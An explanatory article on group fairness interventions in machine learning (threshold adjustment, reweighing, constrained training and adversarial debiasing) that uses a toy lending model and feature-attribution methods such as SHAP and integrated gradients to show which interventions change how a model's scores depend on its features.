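# Fairness Fixes and a Model's Reasoning: What Threshold Adjustment, Reweighing, Constrained Training and Adversarial Debiasing Change and What They Leave Alone

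## Group fairness, model scores and what is meant by a model's reasoning

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that deals with models whose decisions favour one group of people over another. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a treatment, and a model trained on past decisions can reproduce any favouritism in those decisions. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on the basis of which law or ethics forbids disadvantaging people. An intervention is any procedure that a developer applies to make a model's decisions fairer between groups. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) report in *BiMi Sheets* that hundreds of interventions have been published over fifteen years. Most are designed to equalise some statistic of the decisions across groups, such as the share of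 applicants approved.

A model can approve similar applicants from different groups for different reasons without any standard fairness statistic showing a disparity. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, describe two loan applicants from different groups who have nearly identical finances and both get the loan. In a version with only two features, the model approves one mainly for income and the other mainly for job tenure, while approval rates and error rates are the same for both groups.

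Whether anything is wrong here depends on why the grounds differ. Under a single formula applied to everyone, a high earner may score well because of income and a long-serving employee because of tenure, and few people would object to that. It is more worrying if two applicants have similar recorded details but the formula changes with their group.

### From training data to decision

Take a lender that rates applicants on income and job tenure, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes

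score = 0.10 + 0.5 × income + 0.3 × tenure

An applicant with income 0.4 and tenure 0.5 scores 0.45. Income contributes 0.20, tenure contributes 0.15, and the remaining 0.10 is a constant added to every applicant's score. The lender then makes a yes-or-no decision by comparing the score with a threshold. This applicant gets the loan if the threshold is 0.40 but not if it is 0.50.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers 0.10, 0.5 and 0.3 until the scores fit the repayment records of past borrowers. A neural network also computes layers of intermediate numbers, called the hidden representation, between the inputs and the score. These layers let the effect of one input depend on the others, so income can count for more when tenure is short, or for less in certain postcodes. A full decision system therefore goes from training data to a hidden representation, to a score, and then through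 a threshold to a decision. Interventions act at different points in this sequence.

| Intervention | What the developer alters | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing and data repair | The training records, or how much each record counts in training | Pre-processing |
| Training under a fairness constraint | The objective that training pursues, and through it the hidden representation and the score | In-processing |
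| Adversarial debiasing | The same, by adding a second model that tries to guess each person's group | In-processing |
| Threshold adjustment | The cut-off applied to a finished score | Post-processing |

Of the four methods, only threshold adjustment is "post-processing", though the term is sometimes used loosely for all of them. In *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) use it only for methods that work on the output of a trained model, and list reweighing under pre-processing. The distinction matters because reweighing, constrained training and adversarial debiasing all produce a newly trained model, whose weights may differ from the old ones, whereas changing the threshold leaves the old model in place.

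Reweighing works only with a learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each record, as Defrance and colleagues point out. The threshold adjustment method that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) propose in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* needs only a person's score and group at decision time, so a lender can apply it to a score bought from someone else.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The course text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* also counts direct edits to a finished model's parameters as post-processing, and such edits do change the score. It places data resampling between pre-processing and constrained learning. Researchers studying language models have added a fourth category, intra-processing, for methods that change how a finished model behaves in use without training it further.

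### Three fairness criteria

Write A for the applicant's group (0 or 1), Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), R for the score and Ŷ for the decision (1 for approval). Demographic parity means equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving creditworthy applicants in one group and uncreditworthy ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has little training data on the second group and so predicts badly there.

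Their own criterion, equalized odds, compares like with like by fixing the true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1, this equates the true-positive rates, the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves. With y = 0, it equates the false-positive rates, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves. The equalized-odds gap is commonly defined as the larger of the differences between groups in these two rates. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 40 of 100 in a second, and the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each. The gap is zero, but the lender approves 56 applicants in the first group and 44 in the second, so demographic parity fails.

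Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. A score is calibrated within groups if

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and both groups a

so that, of the applicants who score 0.45, 45% repay whichever group they come from. These criteria conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would in fact repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score calibrated within groups can also give repayers the same average score in both groups, and defaulters likewise, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

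All three criteria are limited to group, outcome, and score or decision, so features such as income and tenure do not appear in their formulas. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and chose theirs to be so on purpose, because judging particular features requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions, which they wanted to avoid.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that oblivious tests can't distinguish between some scores that many people would judge differently. They constructed two populations. In the first, one feature, such as the languages spoken at home, merely encodes group membership, and another, such as financial activity, reflects whether people repay. The most accurate score adds the two features, so it profiles people by group. In the second, wealth alone drives repayment and happens to differ between groups, and the most accurate score is just wealth.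 Many people would condemn the first score but hesitate to condemn the second. Because group, outcome and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both populations, any oblivious test must give the same result for both.

### Feature attribution: SHAP and integrated gradients

A model's reasoning here means the way its score depends on the input features, and the term does not imply that the model thinks. The two-feature lender's formula shows this dependence in full. Nobody can see it by reading the parameters of a network that has thousands of them, so researchers use feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one person's score.

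SHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides a model's score among a person's features using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts with the average score over all applicants, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the person. It then reveals the person's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. If the model is nonlinear or the features are correlated, the order matters, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. The contributions and the average score add up to the person's actual score, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only one way of splitting a score into a sum of contributions has this property and two others: absent features get no credit, and a feature never loses credit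 when a change to the model increases its effect.

For a linear model with independent features, the averaging over orders drops out:

contribution of feature j = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the weight of the feature and xⱼ the person's value. Suppose the lender's average applicant has income 0.3 and tenure 0.3, and so a score of 0.34. The applicant who scores 0.45 is 0.11 above that, and SHAP credits 0.05 of the difference to income and 0.06 to tenure. Measured from zero, the contributions were 0.20 and 0.15, with income ahead. The formula and the applicant are the same in both calculations. What changed is the baseline, the point of comparison from which an attribution starts.

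Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend the need for a baseline by appeal to ordinary blame. To hold something responsible for a result is to compare the result with what would have happened in its absence. Their method, integrated gradients, works from the slope of the score in each feature. The slope at the person's own position can mislead. They give the case of a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. For a person at 2 the slope is zero, and a method that looked only there would give the feature no credit for a score that it produced entirely. Integrated gradients therefore follows a straight line from the baseline b to the person x and accumulates the slopes on the way:

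IGⱼ(x; b) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here f is the function that computes the score, ∂f/∂xⱼ is its slope in feature j, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the person. The attributions always add up to the difference between two scores:

Σⱼ IGⱼ(x; b) = f(x) − f(b)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness. The slopes in the lender's formula are constant, so each integral equals the weight. With a baseline of zero, income gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and tenure gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. These add up to 0.35, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.45 and the baseline's score of 0.10.

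A poorly chosen baseline can make a model appear to treat groups differently when it does not. Popoola and Sheppard compare a person who earns 60,000 dollars, in a group that averages 50,000, with a person who earns 62,000 in a group that averages 55,000. If each income is measured from its own group's average, the two receive attributions in proportion to 10 and 7, and the model appears to value the second person's income less. If both are measured from the first group's average, the figures are 10 and 12, which reflects only the 2,000 dollar difference between the incomes. Metrics that compare attributions across groups require a choice of baseline, and *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) does the opposite, holding one person fixed and varying the baseline by group.

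Attribution methods can also disagree. Consider a score equal to the smaller of two features, a baseline of zero for both, and a person with values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, because that feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the person's values. The game-theoretic averaging behind SHAP gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who recommend a method of their own, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. An attribution is therefore evidence about how a score depends on the features, relative to a method and a baseline. A finding that a model's reasoning differs between two groups is stronger if it holds under a different method and a different baseline.

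### Outcome fairness and procedural fairness

Outcome fairness depends on the statistics of a model's decisions, while procedural fairness requires the model to apply the same criteria, in the same way, to comparable people of different groups. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) repeats an earlier definition that "similar data points in two groups should have similar decision process or logic". *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) uses feature attributions to make this "logic" measurable.

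The two kinds of fairness can come apart completely, as a variation on the lender shows. Let it keep its formula for group 0 and swap the weights for group 1:

group 0: score = 0.10 + 0.5 × income + 0.3 × tenure

group 1: score = 0.10 + 0.3 × income + 0.5 × tenure

Suppose that income and tenure have the same distribution in both groups, that they are interchangeable within each group (any pair of values is as common in one order as in the other), and that both matter equally for repayment. The swap then has no effect on the overall pattern of scores and repayments. The two groups have equal approval rates, true-positive rates and false-positive rates, and the score is equally well calibrated in both. Now consider two applicants, one from each group, with income 0.4 and tenure 0.5. The applicant from group 0 scores 0.45, with 0.20 from income and 0.15 from tenure. The applicant from group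 1 scores 0.47, with 0.12 from income and 0.25 from tenure. With a threshold of 0.40, both get the loan, but income contributes more than tenure to the first applicant's score and less than tenure to the second's.

Popoola and Sheppard call this combination hidden procedural bias and argue that US lending law already forbids it. It can harm individual applicants. An applicant with income 0.7 and tenure 0.1 scores 0.48 under the first formula and 0.36 under the second, so they would get a loan in group 0 but be refused in group 1. The rates stay equal because the outcomes are reversed for applicants with long tenure and low income.

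This can happen without a lender writing two formulas. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about the protected attribute, as a postcode often does about race. A network can learn to weigh income differently depending on the postcode, which approximates having a separate formula for each group. Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs does not rule this out because, as Hardt and colleagues note, other features can often predict that attribute.

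The grounds for a decision also matter for the advice people receive. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of two people who differ only in their group. Both receive credit, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more generously in favour of the other. Anyone who relied on those explanations would tell the first to pay down debt and the second to earn more.

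### Three claims about interventions

The complaint that fairness interventions leave a model's reasoning alone can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

**The intervention does not target the reasoning.** Its recipe does not refer to how the score depends on the features, and reading the recipe is enough to check this. For instance, a requirement that the equalized-odds gap stay below 0.05 is defined in terms of groups, outcomes and decisions, without reference to features such as income and tenure.

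**The intervention does not change the reasoning.** This means that the same person receives the same attributions before and after the intervention. If the original lender lowers its threshold from 0.50 to 0.40, the applicant with a score of 0.45 goes from refusal to approval, while income still contributes 0.20 and tenure 0.15. Retraining, however, can change the attributions. Suppose a fairness constraint moved the weights from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.4. The applicant's score would rise only from 0.45 to 0.46, but income would now contribute 0.16 and tenure 0.20. The reasoning would have changed even though nobody intended it to. An analyst can detect such a shift by comparing the constrained model with an unconstrained one, which is the same model trained only for accuracy.

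**The intervention does not make the reasoning more alike across groups.** Comparable people from different groups receive attributions at least as far apart as before. A change in the reasoning doesn't show whether this is true, because it can narrow or widen the gap. If the lender with swapped weights retrains its model, the new weights might be 0.4 and 0.4 for everyone, which would close the gap between its groups. They might instead be 0.6 and 0.2 for one group and 0.2 and 0.6 for the other, which would double it. In the population described above, approval rates, error rates and calibration would match across groups in both cases, so a lender who watched only those figures could not tell which had happened.

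## Threshold adjustment: changing the cut-off for each group

The standard version of threshold adjustment is equalized-odds post-processing, which Hardt and colleagues published together with the equalized-odds criterion. To set it up, a lender needs the scores, groups and repayment outcomes of past applicants, but not the features used to compute the scores.

### From two ROC curves to a set of cut-offs

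The lender begins by working out, separately for each group, the error rates that every possible cut-off would produce. A low cut-off approves most repayers but also many defaulters, and a high one approves few of either. Plotting the false-positive rate across and the true-positive rate upwards gives one point per cut-off, and together the points form the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic):

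C_a(t) = ( P(R ≥ t | A = a, Y = 0), P(R ≥ t | A = a, Y = 1) )

Suppose the lender with one formula for everybody finds these points on its two curves:

| Group | Cut-off | Defaulters approved | Repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 10% | 70% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 20% | 80% |
| 0 | 0.30 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 15% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 30% | 80% |

With a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, the lender approves 80% of repayers in group 0 but only 60% in group 1. Lowering the cut-off for group 1 to 0.40 raises that group's rate to 80%. This satisfies equal opportunity, the same paper's weaker criterion, which compares only true-positive rates. If the ROC curves are continuous, one fixed cut-off per group can always satisfy it. Equalized odds is still not met, because 30% of defaulters in group 1 now get loans, compared with 20% in group 0.

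To match both rates, the lender has to bring both groups to the same point on the diagram. Fixed cut-offs can do this only where the curves meet, which may be only at the two corners where the lender approves everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising the cut-off. Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each applicant from group 0 and applies a cut-off of 0.60 on heads and 0.30 on tails. The group's rates are then the averages of the two rows in the table, 30% and 80%, which match group 1's rates at its fixed cut-off of 0.40. Applicants from group 0 who score 0.60 or more always get the loan, those who score below 0.30 never do, and the coin decides for everyone in between.

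A lender that chooses at random between two cut-offs for a group can reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points on that group's curve. It can therefore reach the whole area between the curve and the diagonal that represents random guessing. The points available for both groups are those where the two areas overlap. The lender picks the one with the lowest expected cost, given what it loses on a bad loan and on turning away a good applicant. If it has only yes-or-no decisions and no scores, it can use a similar procedure that reverses some decisions at random. With two groups, this requires four probabilities, which linear programming can find.

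The upper edge of the overlap follows whichever curve is lower, so the group whose outcomes the score predicts worst limits accuracy for everyone. In the example, the lender could approve 80% of repayers and only 20% of defaulters in group 0, but it approves 30% of those defaulters to match group 1.

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much profit a lender would lose by meeting different fairness criteria, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 with race as the protected attribute. Their hypothetical lender made money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. It earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with one cut-off for all races, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. The researchers recommend collecting better features and more data first, and adjusting the cut-offs only when that is no longer possible.

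The cut-offs must differ by group to have much effect. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of interventions on an early warning system controlled by its vendor, tested a method that tunes a single cut-off for everybody to a weighted mix of fairness and accuracy. Tuning lowered the cut-off from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46, and the results changed only modestly. Moving a shared cut-off changes each group's error rates but does not let the lender adjust one group relative to the other.

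### Why the score's attributions stay the same

If the applicant who scores 0.45 belongs to group 1, lowering that group's cut-off to 0.40 gets them the loan but leaves the contributions of income and tenure at 0.20 and 0.15. The same holds for any model and any attribution of its score. Let f be the function that computes the score from a person's features x. After threshold adjustment, the decision has the form

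D(x, a) = g(f(x), a, U)

where a is the group and U is the outcome of a coin toss, if the method uses one. Setting up the method means choosing g. Now take any quantity T that depends only on the score function, people's features and a fixed baseline or set of comparison data. SHAP values, integrated gradients and the average difference in attributions between two groups are all of this kind. Since g does not enter into T, and f is the same function before and after, T must have the same value before and after. The hidden representation also stays the same, because the network computes it before the score.

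For the lender that swaps the weights on income and tenure between its two groups, no choice of cut-offs will bring the two formulas closer together. Threshold adjustment neither targets nor changes the reasoning behind the score, so it does not make that reasoning more alike across groups.

The method also cannot distinguish between people whose scores are equal for different reasons. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) gives a toy example of two people from an advantaged group who both score 0.9. SHAP attributes 0.3 to race and 0.1 to income for one person, and the reverse for the other. Jain and colleagues argue that if the model must lower one person's score, it should lower the one that owes more to race. A rule that receives only score and group must treat the two people identically or choose between them at random.

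Some other post-processing methods are equivalent to threshold adjustment. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes reject-option classification as changing decisions only for people whose scores fall within a chosen interval, usually around the cut-off. Suppose the lender approves everyone in group 1 who scores between 0.40 and 0.60 and refuses everyone in group 0 who scores in that range. This is the same as setting a cut-off of 0.40 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 0, so the proof covers this case too.

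The proof does not cover methods that replace the score. Pleiss and colleagues proposed one in 2017 to keep scores calibrated while equalising a weighted cost of errors. It picks people at random from the group with the lower error cost and replaces their scores with the group's base rate μ. If it picks a share α of the group, the expected score of a member becomes

(1 − α) × f(x) + α × μ

and within that group each feature's expected contribution shrinks by the share α. The original model is intact, but the lender no longer uses its score for everyone.

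Jain and colleagues modified this method to use attributions to choose whose scores to change, instead of choosing at random. They tested it on data about COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. They chose 224 of 1,555 people, starting with those whose race had contributed most to an unusually favourable or unfavourable score. They describe the group-level results as similar to random selection, although accuracy for African American defendants was 64.3%, compared with 66.5% under random selection. Post-processing can therefore take a model's reasoning into account, but only if somebody supplies the attributions.

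*CAFP* (2026) changes the score more thoroughly. It runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the two predictions. Applied to the lender with swapped weights, this would produce a single formula for everyone:

score = 0.10 + 0.4 × income + 0.4 × tenure

The difference in reasoning between the groups would disappear because that lender's formula depends directly on the group label. If a network instead weighed income differently by postcode, switching the label would not change the postcode, so the averaging would not remove the difference.

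### Explaining the decision or the gap

Using different cut-offs for each group can change the explanation of a decision without changing the explanation of the score. Group membership becomes an input to the decision, so an attribution method may assign it importance.

We can compare the same applicant from group 1 with a baseline person from group 0 who has zero income and zero tenure, and whom the lender would refuse. The cut-offs are fixed at 0.50 for group 0 and 0.40 for group 1. We then switch the baseline's income, tenure and group to the applicant's values one at a time. Switching only income and tenure gives a score of 0.45, which is still too low for group 0. Switching the group and only one of the other two gives a score of 0.30 or 0.25, which is too low for group 1. In any order, the decision changes to approval only at the third switch. SHAP averages over all orders, so it gives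 income, tenure and group one third of the credit each for the decision. If it were attributing the score instead, the group would get no credit.

Integrated gradients is of little use here. The decision is flat everywhere except for a jump at the cut-off, so the slopes the method adds up are zero or undefined.

A third possible object of explanation is the disparity between groups. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, trained a combination of five classifiers on American census records to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, using age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. They then applied the same game-theoretic rule that underlies SHAP, but with men and women as the players. The quantity to divide was the model's true-positive rate relative to the 50% of a random classifier. Writing v for this ratio, the men's part is

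½ × [ v(everyone) + v(men) − v(women) ]

and the women's part is the same with the last two terms exchanged. Before any correction, men accounted for 64.95% of the total and women for 35.05%. After equalized-odds post-processing, the shares were 51.72% and 48.28%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

These shares reflect the smaller gap in true-positive rates that the correction is designed to produce, and they are not evidence that the model had begun to reason about men and women in the same way. Subtracting the women's part from the men's leaves v(men) − v(women), which is the gap in true-positive rates divided by 0.5. This difference fell from 0.482 to 0.047, so the gap fell from about 24 percentage points to about 2. The correction also lowered the total from 1.61 to 1.365, which means that the model identified about 68% of high earners instead of about 80%.

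Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also divided the gap among the four features:

| Feature | Contribution to the gap before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.018 |
| Weekly hours | 0.281 | 0.008 |
| Years of education | 0.067 | 0.001 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | 0.019 |

Before the correction, age and working hours widened the gap in men's favour, and marital status narrowed it. Afterwards, no feature contributed much. These contributions explain the gap, which is a statistic of the decisions. An attribution of any one person's score would have been identical before and after, because the correction acts on the model's outputs. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also point out that a feature may contribute unequally for the two groups even when the gap is zero, because contributions in opposite directions can cancel.

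### When the score lacks the information

Threshold adjustment can use only the information in the score. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this limit ruins the result. Half of all people have the outcome Y = 1. Group membership A matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and a legitimate feature X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is small.

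With ε = 0.05, predicting Y from the group is right 95% of the time, and predicting it from X is right 90% of the time. A model trained only to minimize errors therefore uses the group and ignores X. Everyone in a group then gets the same prediction, so post-processing can't separate those with Y = 1 from those with Y = 0. It can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same prediction or by predicting at random with the same probabilities for everyone, and either way it is right half the time. Predicting from X alone would have satisfied equalized odds with 90% accuracy. The problem is how the model reached its predictions, and changing the cut-offs can't make it use X.

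The example depends on how the model was trained. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score equals the true probability of the outcome given all the features and the group, adjusting it yields the best possible equalized-odds decision rule. Such a score would still reflect X. Woodworth and colleagues reply that, in general, nobody can learn the exact probabilities from limited data, and that the problem returns when the model has to be simple, such as a linear formula with few features. They conclude that training itself has to account for fairness.

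The practical evidence is more favorable to threshold adjustment. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained about 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, most of them from the American census. They compared 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 settings of each. The fairness methods included some that alter the training data and others that constrain training.

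Earlier comparisons were often unfair to threshold adjustment. They typically required it to reach an equalized-odds gap of zero while allowing competing methods a small gap, and the competing methods sometimes started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt fixed the first problem by computing the best cut-offs for any permitted gap. In one of their illustrations, allowing a gap of 0.05 also removed the need for coin tosses. To fix the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses new cut-offs for each group purely for accuracy, recovering the unconstrained model implicit in it. They could then compare all the underlying scores on equal terms.

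In every test, the single most accurate model, with its cut-offs adjusted, matched or beat all the other models at every size of gap, within the margin of statistical error. Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern methods for tabular data already produce scores close to the true probabilities, which would explain why counterexamples like Woodworth's did not arise. They did not test images or text. On three of the five main census tasks, however, the most accurate underlying score came from a model trained with a fairness method. The method helped there by producing a better score, to which Cruz and Hardt then applied new cut-offs.

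For the question of reasoning, their result on income prediction is telling. The most accurate model there was an unconstrained one with an equalized-odds gap of 0.38 across four racial groups. By changing cut-offs, Cruz and Hardt could bring that gap down to any level they wanted, while every person's score, and every attribution of it, stayed as it was. Two systems can therefore sit at opposite ends of the usual fairness scale and share the same reasoning. (Theory gives a related reason for the method's success, since thresholds are often the optimum that constrained training is looking for.)

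### What can go wrong in use

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, the threshold adjustment tool in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, in eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to farm lending. Two used the same data. Narla measured disparity mainly as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions, and set the cut-offs to reduce that difference.

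The method reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where it began above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 0.05. In farm lending, for instance, one model's disparity rose from 0.009 to 0.031. Four combinations are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since two of them use the farm lending data, where the "groups" are types of business.

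The five failures at high disparity had more to do with measurement and set-up than with the method itself. Four of them disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, whose rates could swing the whole measure. The fifth involved a random forest, a type of model that can fit its training data almost perfectly. Cut-offs chosen on the same training data worked poorly on new cases, and the disparity on a set of student records rose from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate data, the disparity fell to 0.007.

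Equal rates can also hide a large change for everyone. On data from Lending Club, an American lending platform, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest. The adjusted cut-offs brought that ratio to 0.97, but mostly by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, when only about 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of this rise may have come from Narla also setting the toolkit to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

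### Small corrections to an existing model

A bank that has spent months validating a model may want to correct it without starting again, and may also want to know what the correction does. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, designed a method for this called COMMOD. It keeps the old model and learns a second, simple one that multiplies the old score by a factor r(x):

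new score = σ( r(x) × logit f(x) )

The logit, ln(f / (1 − f)), is zero at a score of 0.5, negative below it and positive above. σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 leaves the score unchanged, while a negative factor moves it to the other side of 0.5 and reverses the decision. For the applicant at 0.45, a factor of −1 would give 0.55, and a factor of 0.5 would give 0.475, which is still a refusal.

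Training rewards accuracy and fairness and penalises factors far from 1. The factor is a linear combination of a few "concepts", each a weighted sum of a small number of features, so a reviewer can see which features determine the correction. Unlike threshold adjustment with group-specific cut-offs, the method doesn't require a person's group at decision time.

On the COMPAS data, one corrected model changed 8% of the original decisions. The ratio of the two groups' positive prediction rates rose from 0.60 to 0.78 (1 is parity), while accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. One of the two concepts mainly picked out older defendants, and the other a category of crime. Across COMPAS and a law school dataset, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that COMMOD changed fewer decisions than three competing methods at similar accuracy and fairness, although the advantage was small where the correction was slight.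 They also trained small decision trees to predict which decisions each method had changed, and the trees did best on COMMOD's changes.

COMMOD changes how the score depends on the features, so the invariance proof does not apply to it. It also makes that change easier to understand, which few fairness methods are designed to do. But its fairness target is still a statistic of the predictions, and its training objective does not compare the attributions of similar people from different groups. If the original model weighted income differently for the two groups, a correction that equalised their approval rates could leave that difference unchanged.

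## Reweighing and repairing the training data

Pre-processing aims to break the link between group and outcome before training starts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out several ways to do this. They also examined separate cut-offs for each group, which gave good combinations of accuracy and equality. They rejected these cut-offs because applying them requires knowing each person's group at decision time, and they thought it contradictory to use the group in a decision that should not depend on it. Their own methods use the group only during training.

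Deleting group membership, such as sex, from the records often does little to reduce the gap between groups' predictions. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on American census records to predict who has a high income. The tree gave men the favourable prediction more often than women, by 16.48 percentage points when it could use sex as an input and 16.65 points when it could not. On Dutch census records, though, deleting sex reduced the gap from 34.91 to 17.92 points.

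### How the weights work

Reweighing keeps every record and changes how much each one counts in training. A record from group a with outcome y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is how common this combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data.

Suppose a lender has 100 past borrowers, 60 from group 0 and 40 from group 1, and 50 of the 100 repaid. If group and outcome were unrelated, 30 of the 100 would be repayers from group 0. There are actually 40, so each repayer from group 0 gets a weight of 30/40 = 0.75.

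| Group | Outcome | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repaid | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| 0 | Defaulted | 20 | 1.50 | 30 |
| 1 | Repaid | 10 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 1 | Defaulted | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |

Weighting changes the repayment rates from 67% and 25% to 50% in both groups. In training, the algorithm multiplies its error on each record by that record's weight, so misjudging a repayer from group 1 counts three times as much as misjudging a defaulter from the same group. Two repayers from the same group always get the same weight, whatever their income or tenure, so reweighing does not target how the model uses those features.

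For learning algorithms that can't take weights, Kamiran and Calders copy some records and drop others in the same proportions. They also tested preferential sampling, which copies or drops the records closest to the decision boundary, and "massaging", which changes those records' outcomes. On the American census data, both methods gave better combinations of accuracy and equality than reweighing. With one type of classifier, preferential sampling cut the gap between men and women from 17.93 points to 0.11.

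### If the model sees the group label

The effect of the weights is easiest to work out for an ideal model, one with enough data and flexibility to learn the true probability of repayment, p(x, a), for a person with features x in group a. After weighting, each repayer in that group counts w(a, 1) times and each defaulter w(a, 0) times. The odds of repayment that the model learns are therefore the true odds multiplied by w(a, 1) / w(a, 0). Writing q for the new score and taking logarithms gives

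logit q(x, a) = logit p(x, a) + log( w(a, 1) / w(a, 0) )

The last term depends only on the group. For group 0 it is log(0.75 / 1.5) = log 0.5, or about −0.69, which halves the odds. For group 1 it is log(2 / 0.67) = log 3, or about 1.10, which triples them. An applicant who would have scored 0.45 without weighting now scores 0.29 if in group 0 and 0.71 if in group 1.

This is equivalent to changing the thresholds. A cut-off of 0.50 on the new score approves the same people as cut-offs of 0.67 for group 0 and 0.25 for group 1 on the old one. If the attribution method treats the features as independent, income and tenure contribute the same log-odds as before, and only the group's contribution changes. If income counted for more in group 0 than in group 1, it still does. Contributions to the probability can change, because a given shift in log-odds moves a probability further near 0.5 than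 near 0 or 1.

Equal repayment rates in the weighted records do not guarantee equal approval rates among real applicants, who are not weighted. If the features predicted repayment perfectly, everyone's odds would be zero or infinite, and halving or tripling them would change nothing. The lender would still approve 67% of group 0 and 25% of group 1. If the features carried no information about repayment within each group, everyone would score 0.50. Real data fall between these cases, so the size of the correction depends on how well the features predict repayment.

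If the records show true repayment, the weights also distort an accurate score, making it overstate group 1's chances of repaying and understate group 0's. Kamiran and Calders also had other cases in mind, such as an employment bureau whose past matches favoured white men for senior posts. The recorded outcomes in that case are suspect, but the formula for the weights is the same.

### If the model does not see the group label

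Kamiran and Calders wanted the group hidden at decision time, and that changes the result. The model now has to give one score to everyone with the same features, whichever group they belong to. The ideal score satisfies

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = Σₐ w(a, 1) P(A = a, Y = 1 | x) / Σₐ w(a, 0) P(A = a, Y = 0 | x)

The correction now depends on x, because the features indicate how likely the person is to belong to each group.

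Take applicants with the same finances, half of whom repay regardless of group or postcode. In one postcode 10% of these applicants belong to group 1, and in another 90% do. An accurate unweighted model ignores the postcode and gives them all 0.50. Now apply the weights from the table to 100 such applicants in the second postcode:

- repayers: 45 × 2 + 5 × 0.75 = 93.75
- defaulters: 45 × 0.67 + 5 × 1.5 = 37.5

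The weighted repayment rate is 93.75 / 131.25, or 0.71. The same calculation for the first postcode gives 0.38. The postcode has no bearing on whether these people repay, but training now rewards the model for using it because it helps predict their group.

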